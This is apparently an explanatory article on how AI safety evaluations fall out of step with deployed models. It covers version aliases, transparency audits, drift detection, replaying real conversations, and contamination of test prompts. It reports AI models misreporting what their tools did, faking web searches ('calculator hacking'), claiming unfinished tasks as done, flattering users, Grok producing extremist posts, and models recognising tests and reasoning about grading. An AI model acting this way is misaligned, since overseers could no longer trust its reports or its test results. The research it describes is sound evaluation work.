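| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 |
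| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash |

No version served under the name "deepseek-chat" lasted longer than five months, and V3.1-Terminus lasted a week. If a company had tested "deepseek-chat" on 15 September 2025, its results would have been two versions out of date by the end of the month. DeepSeek scheduled the name to be retired on 24 July 2026.

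DeepSeek named and dated each version, so none of these was a silent update. But the log contains little that would help a customer revise a safety claim. The March 2025 entry lists a rise from 75.9 to 81.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, along with better translation and more attractive web pages. None of the "deepseek-chat" entries includes a figure for refusals, bias or resistance to jailbreaks, so a customer who had tested the old version for these would have had to test again.

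A version number in the name doesn't guarantee a fixed model. On 31 July 2026 DeepSeek began serving a retrained model under the name "deepseek-v4-flash", but left its own app and website unchanged. Six weeks later it retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed requests for that name to V4.1 Flash. Since November, customers who use the newer alias "deepseek-flash" have been able to turn on a safety check that reviews the model's input and output, so two customers can call that name on the same day and get systems with different safeguards.

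### What outsiders can verify

DeepSeek's log is public, so anyone can reconstruct the history of the alias. Abraham and Bucknall investigated how much of this information other companies provide. They scored nine developers and seven hosting companies using only public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. The scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs and safety reports, plus four more for the hosts. The developers averaged 44% of the available points. OpenAI received 23 of 37 points and Meta received 8, though access to parts of Meta's API required joining a waiting list.

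| What an outsider can find | Developers (of nine) |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 |
| Documentation of a name fixed to one snapshot | 5 |
| Terms of service that permit outside benchmarking | 3 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
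| A way to trace an API response to the evaluation of that snapshot | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a particular version | 0 |

OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives safety scores by category for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers, however, call snapshots with names like "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores. Anthropic came closest to showing that the version tested is the version served. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can call by name. However, some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards, so they estimate the worst case and don't describe the product.

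The zero for tracing a response does not show that companies served something other than what they tested. To pass, a company would have to let outsiders confirm that the weights, system prompt and filters behind a response match those in the evaluation. A company that served exactly what it had tested would still fail if customers had to take its word for it. Abraham and Bucknall themselves write that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. One person did all the scoring, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, so nobody knows how closely a second scorer working alone would have agreed.

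Better proof is at least partly possible. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each version with a content hash, a short code calculated from the files, so any change to the files changes the code. A tester can record the code and later check whether the host still offers the same files. The customer still relies on the host to run the files it lists. For a closed chatbot, the code would also have to cover the prompt, filters and routing, which may change far more often than the weights.

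Outsiders could instead rerun the safety tests, but the companies' terms may discourage them. Cohere's terms prohibit using its service for benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly extend to benchmarking. In July 2025, around the time the two companies tested each other's models, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Academics have still published critical results, as Gringras did for models from four of the six companies, but a business that depends on the API might be more cautious.

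A second audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also found that none of the seven developers and six hosts it examined had public documents connecting an evaluation to the served system. This audit and Abraham and Bucknall's address the same question in very similar terms and may share authors or data, so it is safer not to count the second as independent confirmation.

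The ICML audit adds four small tests of behaviour. One examined replies that steer the user towards something safer without refusing. The other three compared DeepSeek V3 at different endpoints (the addresses to which customers' programs send requests), one deployment in different languages, and responses to fixed prompts over 30 days. Behaviour could vary in each of these ways, but the audit could not identify the cause. A difference between languages, for example, may already have existed when the developer ran its own tests, so it isn't necessarily a sign of a later update.

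### One model at several hosts

Hosting companies can each run the same model differently. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq, which hosts the same weights, does not. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks. A host can also keep serving an old version after its developer has stopped. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service scheduled the model's retirement for 143 days later.

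The forum post *The name is not the model* describes reaching one model by two routes, using a system prompt that contained no rule about strict refusal. About one in ten refusals on one route cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" directive, while none did on the other. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of software may have supplied it, and a customer cannot tell which.

### Changed, but not necessarily less safe

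The two audits show that outsiders cannot verify whether a product is the version covered by its safety report, but they don't show that products are less safe than the versions their developers tested. Showing that would require measuring the same system at different times, and the few such measurements that exist have mixed results.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated a bias audit over 13 months. Language models read a start-up pitch in which only the founder's name and university varied, then decided whether to invest and how much. The first round, in September 2025, tested four models. By the following September, providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third model from the access route Facchini was using. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias was significantly different. Its preference for founders from elite universities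 had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size.

Every model in every round favoured the elite graduates, so the first audit's warning was still correct a year later, although its figures were out of date. Facchini argues that such a bias is common to the whole class of models, probably because they learn from similar data, and that it will persist across versions. By the same reasoning, an old score is a less reliable guide to a flaw that only one model has, such as a weakness to a particular jailbreak.

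Other researchers have looked for changes of any kind. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, exploit the fact that a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, or piece of text, and that some APIs report the highest of these. They send the single letter "x" many times, ask for one token in reply, and average the logarithm of each token's probability. Later they do it again and calculate

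S = average over tokens of |earlier mean − later mean|

The probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed. To allow for this, the researchers randomly shuffle the two sets of replies together many times and check whether the real S is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. In trials on small open models, the method could detect one additional training step. Hourly monitoring costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a method that repeats a short benchmark.

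Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models with public weights. Their method cannot distinguish a weakened safeguard from a new graphics card. It also works only where the API reports probabilities, as 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), by some of the same researchers, describes a later method that needs only the text of the replies. It uses inputs for which the model is almost evenly split between two next tokens, so a tiny change in the model can noticeably alter how often it picks each one. The researchers demonstrated it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

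A drop in ability is easier to interpret than a shift in probabilities. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash on its low reasoning setting ranged from 71% to 87% across four dates with the same test set-up. On the high setting, it ranged only from 89% to 97%. Accuracy doesn't measure safety, but Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge model in Gringras's experiment, and drift in a judge model can raise or lower a safety score even when the model under test hasn't changed.

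Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that examining a model's answers before an update cannot guarantee that it will remain aligned after further training. They cite earlier work in which additional training made models lose their resistance to jailbreaks. Their argument leaves open how often ordinary commercial updates do such damage. Many updates are meant to make a product safer, and a developer that fixes a newly discovered jailbreak also makes the model's published score out of date.

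### Grok's update of July 2025

In July 2025, a change outside the model led xAI's chatbot Grok to publish extremist posts on the social network X and call itself "MechaHitler". According to the company's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July xAI changed some code that requests passed through before reaching the model. The change unexpectedly added "a set of deprecated instructions" that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. It was live for 16 hours before xAI took the chatbot offline.

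The old instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. xAI said these instructions led the chatbot to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, even when they were extremist. The company blamed the instructions, not the underlying language model. If that is right, a benchmark run on the model alone would have given the same score on 6 July as on 8 July.

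xAI had an interest in this explanation, because a faulty instruction is easier to remove than a faulty model. Elon Musk, who runs the company, gave a slightly different emphasis when he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". A model that adopts extremist views when its instructions leave room for them arguably has a weakness of its own. A test with several system prompts might have found it, whereas one with only the approved prompt might not.

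Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which X users received a Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and the July one on a bad update. Harmful updates can also come through a new version of the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. After the July incident, xAI said it would add Grok's new system prompt to its existing public collection on GitHub. Outsiders can notice edits that xAI publishes there, but they would not see an accidental one like that of 7 July unless the published copy came directly from the running system.

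### When a change should trigger new tests

Laws and codes of practice often require companies to act after a "material" or "substantial" change, without defining how large the change must be. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing these words with three triggers. A large shift in ability or refusals on a fixed set of tests, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation. A smaller but measurable drift in behaviour would require the developer to update its documentation. An edit to a component such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing would require a log entry within a set period. The numerical thresholds they give are only illustrative.

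Drift can be simple to calculate. *RADE* (2026) compares what two versions do with the same requests:

D = probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes

An outcome here is a category, such as answering or refusing. Suppose a developer updates its model, and the new version handles the six requests that the old one got wrong but gives unsafe answers to six others. The benchmark score is still 2%, but 12 of the 300 outcomes (4%) have changed, and somebody should read those 12 answers. Outcomes may also change between runs of the same version if the model varies its wording at random, so the developer would first need to measure how many change between two runs of the old version.

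*RADE* cautions that a change can be an improvement, and that D misses changes within a category. For example, if both versions answer a question about poisons and the new one adds the dose, D does not change. If the set of requests is fixed, developers could also keep behaviour steady on those requests while it drifts elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall expect rotating or secret tests to reduce this problem but not remove it.

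The triggers would cost developers money and reduce their flexibility. Rerunning 300 prompts is cheap, but a full re-evaluation may include days of work by experts trying to break the safeguards. Companies would also give regulators more information that could be used against them. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge these drawbacks, and reply that makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices already work under rules on disclosing and retesting changes. The comparison is imperfect, since a chatbot's filter may need correcting within hours. A developer that learns of a dangerous jailbreak should not have to wait for a full evaluation before blocking it. The component trigger would allow this, because it requires only a record within a set period. The capability trigger would need an exception that lets developers act first in emergencies and test afterward.

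Facchini also wants new audits to be done when a model changes, rather than on a fixed schedule. New York City, for example, requires employers to commission a bias audit of automated hiring tools and accepts the result for up to a year. In Facchini's study, providers promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model, and they gave less notice than promised in both cases that could be checked. Facchini therefore proposes requiring providers to announce changes and to identify the exact version in every response.

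Customers can do some of this themselves. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, suggest that a business write down how the model must behave in its product, keep tests for each kind of risk, and block any update that fails them. The pharmacy, for example, might require its chatbot to always ask about other medicines. The method works as long as the old snapshot remains available. Once the provider retires it, the pharmacy must accept the new version, change supplier or switch the chatbot off. A business that runs an open model on its own computers avoids this problem but has to find and install safety fixes itself.

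Disclosure rules also need someone who can catch companies that don't comply. Cheap monitoring could reveal a change missing from the log, and a researcher could then rerun the safety tests to see whether it mattered. That researcher might be breaching the current terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall therefore combine their triggers with a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark in good faith, on conditions such as publishing their methods and notifying the provider.

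## Whether test prompts resemble real use

A developer can serve exactly the version it tested and still misjudge how often that version fails, because it chose the test prompts for a specific purpose. The hypothetical developer's 300 prompts all ask for something harmful, while most people use its chatbot for everyday tasks such as finding a recipe or getting help with a spreadsheet. This contradicts the developer's fourth assumption, that the prompts resemble real use.

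The main content test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) consists of real conversations, but OpenAI selected ones that its existing models had handled badly. The company warns that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic", where "production traffic" means the messages users ordinarily send.

### From a score to a rate in use

To turn test results into a rate in use, a developer has to know how often each kind of request occurs:

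deployed failure rate = sum over contexts of (share of use × failure rate in that context)

A context can be any group of uses that the developer wants to treat separately, such as homework, medical questions or attempts to get round the safeguards. The shares must add up to 1. Yu and colleagues' estimates for self-harm and hate are each one term of this sum. Benchmarks often give failure rates for only the riskiest contexts.

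Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's uses are adversarial, meaning the user is trying to make it misbehave, and the developer has to choose between two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on adversarial prompts | 2% | 10% |
| Failure rate on ordinary prompts | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial failures per 100,000 uses | 2 | 10 |
| Ordinary failures per 100,000 uses | 50 | 10 |
| All failures per 100,000 uses | 52 | 20 |

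Model A's overall failure rate in use is 0.001 × 0.02 + 0.999 × 0.0005, or about 0.00052. A would fail one-fifth as often as B on an adversarial benchmark, but more than twice as often in use.

This ranking depends heavily on the 0.1% share of adversarial use. If that share were 0.5%, the two models would fail about equally often, and above that A would do better. Yu and colleagues report that 9,845 of 1,039,785 queries in WildChat, a public collection of chats, matched well-known jailbreak patterns. At about 1%, A would fail 70 times per 100,000 uses and B 110 times. WildChat's users came for free access to a chatbot, so the share among a company's paying customers could be very different. A developer has to measure the share on its own product.

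A simple count also treats all failures as equally bad. An ordinary failure might be an invented book title, and an adversarial one might be working malware. If each adversarial failure counts as much as w ordinary ones, A's total is 50 + 2w and B's is 10 + 10w. The totals are equal when w is 5. If one piece of malware is as bad as 100 invented titles, A scores 250 and B 1,010, so A is safer despite having more failures. This is the main argument for stress tests, which concentrate on rare situations where a failure would do the most damage and can support claims about those situations. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", citing difficult requests from real use and attacks by human testers. Shortening this to "significantly safer" extends the claim to ordinary use.

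Total harm also depends on how many people use the product. In a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short in 12.5% of responses to scenarios about suicide attempts. But they estimated the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because they put ChatGPT's share of this use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. These are rough estimates of exposure, and nobody has observed the harm itself.

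### How many prompts it takes

If a developer tested a random sample of real messages, it wouldn't need to list the contexts, because each would turn up about as often as it does in use. The difficulty is that failures are rare. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n random prompts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails on 1% of prompts has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 300. A model that passes all 300 could therefore still have a true failure rate near 1%, which would mean 100,000 failures a day on a service with ten million daily conversations. When a model passes all n prompts in a test, the upper limit on its failure rate is approximately 3/n.

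A random sample of 300 would also be too small to distinguish models A and B. If 0.1% of use is adversarial, A would have an 86% chance of passing every prompt and B a 94% chance. On 300 adversarial prompts, A would fail about six and B about 30. Stress tests can therefore reveal differences between models with far fewer prompts than a sample of ordinary use would need.

### Replaying real conversations

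Large chatbot companies have enormous samples of real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step procedure that OpenAI uses to forecast a new model's failures from old conversations.

1. The researchers draw random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
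2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Judge models with fixed instructions count the known kinds. The share of replies that show each kind is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judges grade the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a customer asked the pharmacy's old chatbot about back pain, read its answer, and then mentioned his blood thinner and asked about doses. In the simulation, the new model would receive both of his messages and the old chatbot's first answer, and would reply to the question about doses. The simulation replaces only that reply, so it can't show how he would have reacted to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not noticeably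 improve the forecasts.

One study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of failure, of which eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or extremist propaganda, and nine concern misconduct by the model, such as inventing web search results. The sample excluded business customers, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study's forecasts are therefore most reliable for ordinary consumer chats.

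### Simulation against difficult prompts

Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with the difficult-prompt tests in OpenAI's system cards on nine categories of disallowed content. They examined three releases, which gave 27 changes in failure rate from one model to the next. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these, and the difficult prompts in seven.

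Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. Every model had passed every extremism prompt, so the test could not show whether the real rate would rise or fall. The real rate rose about 18-fold, then fell, then rose again. In the other ten cases, the difficult prompts were right seven times and the simulation nine times. Much of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from the extremism prompts. This is a real weakness, but harder prompts might fix it.

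The figure of 12 out of 13 also somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 20 times and the difficult prompts did so 16 times. Many of the other changes were so small that their direction hardly matters.

The results for GPT-5.4 show how little a score on difficult prompts reveals about frequency.

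| Category | Unsafe answers to difficult prompts | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Actual rate per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |

On the difficult prompts, GPT-5.4 failed far more often on graphic violence than on sexual content. In real use, however, disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as disallowed violence. The test failure rate was about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and about 1,200 times the real rate for violence, so no single factor converts test rates into real rates.

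OpenAI has used such a factor for another test, which measures bias. The test gives a model more than 600 prompts that had often produced stereotyped answers from an older model, and checks whether replies differ for users with typically male or female names. OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times as difficult as normal use, so it divides the result by ten in the GPT-5.4 card. The adjusted score can still rank models on these prompts. Using it to estimate bias in ordinary use assumes that the ratio is the same for every model, which the figures for disallowed content give good reason to doubt.

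Williams and colleagues tried a more careful conversion. For each category, they used the three earlier models to fit a line:

log(real rate) = α × log(rate on difficult prompts) + β

They then used the line to estimate GPT-5.4's actual failure rate, but the simulation came closer in six of nine categories. For help with non-violent crime, the line gave 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies and the simulation gave 12.0, while the actual rate was 11.4. For harassment, the line was closer. The line was fitted to only three points, so the method might improve as more models are added.

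OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results from both methods, which raise different concerns. On difficult prompts, the rate of unsafe answers involving gore rose from 20.0% for GPT-5.5 to 29.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the result for sexual content barely changed. The simulation predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, a fall of about 40% in bad responses on mental health, and no other significant change. OpenAI judged the rise in sexual content acceptable because the absolute rate was still low. The rise could also be due to chance, because OpenAI used a lenient significance test that gives a false alarm for about one in ten categories whose true rate hasn't changed.

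A company that used only the difficult prompts would have worried about gore and missed a possible change in something much more common. If it had used only the simulation, it would not have known that the new model was easier to push into gory descriptions.

### Where the forecasts failed

The cheapest forecast is that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues tested whether simulation beats it, scoring each forecast for GPT-5.4 with the negative log-likelihood:

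NLL = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)]

Here N is the number of real replies they graded, K is the number that failed, and p is the forecast rate. The score rises as the real count becomes less likely under the forecast, so lower is better. The simulation scored lower than the assumption of unchanged rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was no better (p-value = 0.66).

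Two categories largely account for this tie. GPT-5.4 misreported what its tools had done in 207 of every 100,000 replies, up from 65 for GPT-5.2. The simulation had forecast 198, much closer than the old rate. But it also forecast 127 cases of fabricated facts per 100,000, while the actual rate rose from 268 to 322, so here the old rate was closer. The simulation's gain over the old rate in the first category and its loss in the second almost cancel out.

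The largest relative error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change would have given 11.0, which is much closer. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

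To find the cause of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect replay would have reproduced the real rates. The largest errors appeared in this replay too, so they came mainly from the test set-up and not from changes in what users asked. Without the set-up errors, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the replayed replies went through different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since corrected this mismatch. When OpenAI repeated the check on disallowed content for the GPT-5.6 card, the typical error was a factor of 1.2, which suggests that the correction worked.

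Most forecasts were closer than the one for calculator hacking. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically lead to a forecast of about 7 or 15. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it seems, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others, and anyone who knew which ones were common under the old model would also get a high correlation.

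Williams and colleagues publicly registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they improved the simulation, and on 20 April they registered new predictions, before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The original predictions were not significantly better than those from difficult prompts (p = 0.13), but the revised ones were (p = 0.006). The team then found two mistakes in its analysis, both of which had favoured its own method, and correcting them weakened the result to p = 0.047. The team doesn't count this figure as confirmation, because it made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

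The method differs most from a benchmark in its fifth step, checking the forecast after release. OpenAI has already had to skip this step once. In its card for GPT-5.6, the company says it had changed its software so much that it could not fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release. OpenAI promises to prioritize such checks in future cards.

### Failures too rare to sample

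Even a perfect replay would probably miss the rarest failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing a single case. OpenAI says that in these experiments the method could not measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and it describes simulation as a complement to stress tests and human red-teaming. Developers could sample risky conversations more heavily and then adjust their estimates for the oversampling. This wouldn't help with requests that people start making only after a new model can fulfil them, since no old conversation contains them.

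*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses a different kind of rarity. A model may answer the same prompt safely thousands of times and harmfully once, and a service with billions of queries a day will eventually produce that one answer. Asking the real model again and again would be slow, so the method uses an altered version that is very similar but much more willing to give harmful answers. It then corrects for the alteration with importance sampling:

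chance of harm = average over the altered model's answers of [harm × (probability of the answer from the real model ÷ its probability from the altered model)]

Harm is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one. An answer that the altered model gives often but the real model almost never gives receives a very small weight. The result is the failure rate for one prompt, so the developer still has to find out how often users send prompts like it.

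### Conversations that do not look like tests

Replayed conversations also have the advantage of looking less like tests than invented ones, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Williams and colleagues used three measures of how test-like the material seemed to GPT-5.2. They gave the full record of each conversation to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it came from a test. They also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 writes before answering for statements that someone was testing its alignment and, separately, for any thoughts about how its work would be checked or graded, which they call metagaming.

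| Material | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

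Scheming here means secretly working against the people in charge, and reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended. The model recognised tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

The contrast is very large, and simulated conversations differ little from real ones on any of the three measures. But the comparison leaves out OpenAI's difficult prompts, which also come from real conversations. OpenAI says that tests drawn from real use don't have this problem. The result is good evidence for using real conversations instead of invented scenarios, but it doesn't show that a random sample of real conversations is harder to recognise than a sample of difficult ones.

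### Agents and their tools

An agent's next step depends on the state of the files, websites and programs it works with, which may have changed since the original conversation. A developer can't safely test an unreleased model on live systems, because the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate tool responses in about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could use the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4 then compared a real and a simulated version of each session to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where guessing would give 50%.

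The researchers had refined the simulator over eight rounds against a judge of this kind, so another judge might find flaws that GPT-5.4 missed. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 gave rates of misconduct close to the real ones, which is a more useful sign of realism. OpenAI has since used the method for a flagship release, GPT-6 Astra. The analyst firm Futurum Group reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

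Public benchmarks for agents may be no closer to real use. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 of them and finds that only five run the agent in a realistic software container or a live environment. In 26, the agent has a restricted set of tools and may look safe because it lacks the means to do harm. The review finds no benchmark whose results researchers had checked against records of real incidents.

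### Old public chats as a substitute

OpenAI tested its own method on its own models and user conversations, with its own judge models and difficult prompts for comparison. The paper reports results that are awkward for the company, which makes it more credible. But outsiders can't repeat the study because the conversations are private.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) asked whether researchers could use public conversations instead. Both work at OpenAI and took part in the first study. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users let WildChat's creators publish their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. WildChat is an unpromising substitute because about two thirds of the conversations they sampled contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

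Williams and colleagues had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each of roughly 100,000 public WildChat conversations, graded the replies in 19 categories, and compared the results with rates from real ChatGPT use. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimated rates were, on average, within about a factor of three of the real ones. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on these prompts at about the rate seen in real use, although the models in the original chats had never done it. Tests on the public chats identified the better of two models in a given category 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but a poor basis for choosing a supplier.

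The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents, such as claiming to have finished a task or promising to work on it in the background. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. The same article reports an average error of 3.6 across all eight kinds of misconduct, which is hard to reconcile with the 37 because the six make up most of the eight. The two figures probably come from different calculations, so the 37 suggests a large difference but may not be an exact ratio. Larger errors in these categories make sense, because few people in 2023 gave a chatbot long tasks with tools.

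Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which helps a judge decide whether a false statement was deliberate. Without this reasoning, the average error for misconduct rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, though errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An outside researcher could therefore use WildChat to get a rough idea of common failures in conversation, but should not use it to assess an agent.

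### Agreement with an artificial test

Sheahan and Carroll also found that invented scenarios can rank models much as real prompts do. They gave 10,000 real user prompts from WildChat to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without telling it what to look for. They then compared the resulting ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that makes up long conversations to draw out dangerous behaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. For the 11 models in both sets, the rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order.

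The close agreement between the Petri and WildChat results is surprising, because Petri's scenarios are entirely artificial and WildChat's conversations are mostly short and mundane. One explanation is that the same general tendency shapes a model's behavior in everyday chats and when the stakes are high. If so, researchers can learn about real use from artificial tests and about rare dangers from everyday chats.

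Sheahan and Carroll offer a more cautious explanation, that Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as made-up facts or giving in too easily to the user, rather than on the serious misconduct it was designed to find. Both methods would then measure general quality. They say they don't know which explanation is right. Release dates may add to the agreement, since newer models did better on both measures, and any two scores that improve over time will both rank newer models above older ones.

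The judge, an OpenAI model, could also have favoured models from its own company. Replacing it with o3 left the ranking of the 15 models almost unchanged, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would be a better check. Researchers could separate the two explanations for the agreement by recalculating the Petri ranking from its most serious scenarios alone and checking whether it still matches the ranking from everyday chats.

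## Leaked test questions and models that recognise tests

The invented developer's fifth assumption is that its model has neither learned the 300 prompts nor recognised them as a test. If it has done either, the 2% may be a poor guide to how the model handles similar requests from customers. The two problems can occur separately, because a model can be trained on leaked prompts without recognising them as a test, and it can recognise a test it has never seen before.

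### How prompts leak

Researchers post benchmarks on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, and quote examples in papers and blogs. Developers gather training text from the same web, so the prompts reach the training data unless someone removes them. Many benchmark authors add a canary string, a unique run of characters, to their files so that developers can search for it and discard the files. The string doesn't help when a blogger copies prompts into an article without it.

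Leaked questions affect a safety test differently from a test with an answer key. A model that has seen a mathematics problem with its solution can repeat the solution, but seeing a request for a phishing email does not alone teach a model to refuse it. The greater risk probably comes later, when developers train the model to refuse by showing it harmful requests with good replies. Those examples may include the benchmark's own prompts, or close imitations that staff wrote after a poor score. The model may then refuse the benchmark's request for an email posing as a bank but agree to write one posing as a parcel service.

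Such training isn't cheating in itself, because it makes the product safer for the practised requests. A customer who asks for the bank email now gets a refusal too. But it is a mistake to treat 300 practised requests as a sample of all harmful requests. Leaks could also make a score worse, because some collections of jailbreaks print harmful answers next to the prompts, and a model that trains on them might learn to comply.

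### How to detect contamination

The most direct check for leaked questions is an overlap search, in which the developer searches the training text for short runs of consecutive words from each prompt. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models, because the companies keep their training data private. A search for exact words also misses translations and paraphrases, and a match doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the copy.

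Outsiders can instead reword the published prompts or write fresh ones to the same specification. A contaminated model should do better on the published set. But a fresh prompt may simply be harder, so testers also need a control model whose training ended before the benchmark came out:

contamination effect = (tested model's failure rate on fresh prompts − its rate on published prompts) − (the same difference for the control model)

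Suppose the developer's model gives unsafe answers to 2% of the published prompts and 7% of the fresh ones, while a control model that never saw the published prompts gives them to 9% and 10%. The fresh prompts are then about one point harder for the control, so contamination could explain the other four points of the developer's five-point gap. With 300 separate prompts in each set, however, the standard error of the four-point estimate is about three points, so the developer would need several times as many prompts to rule out chance.

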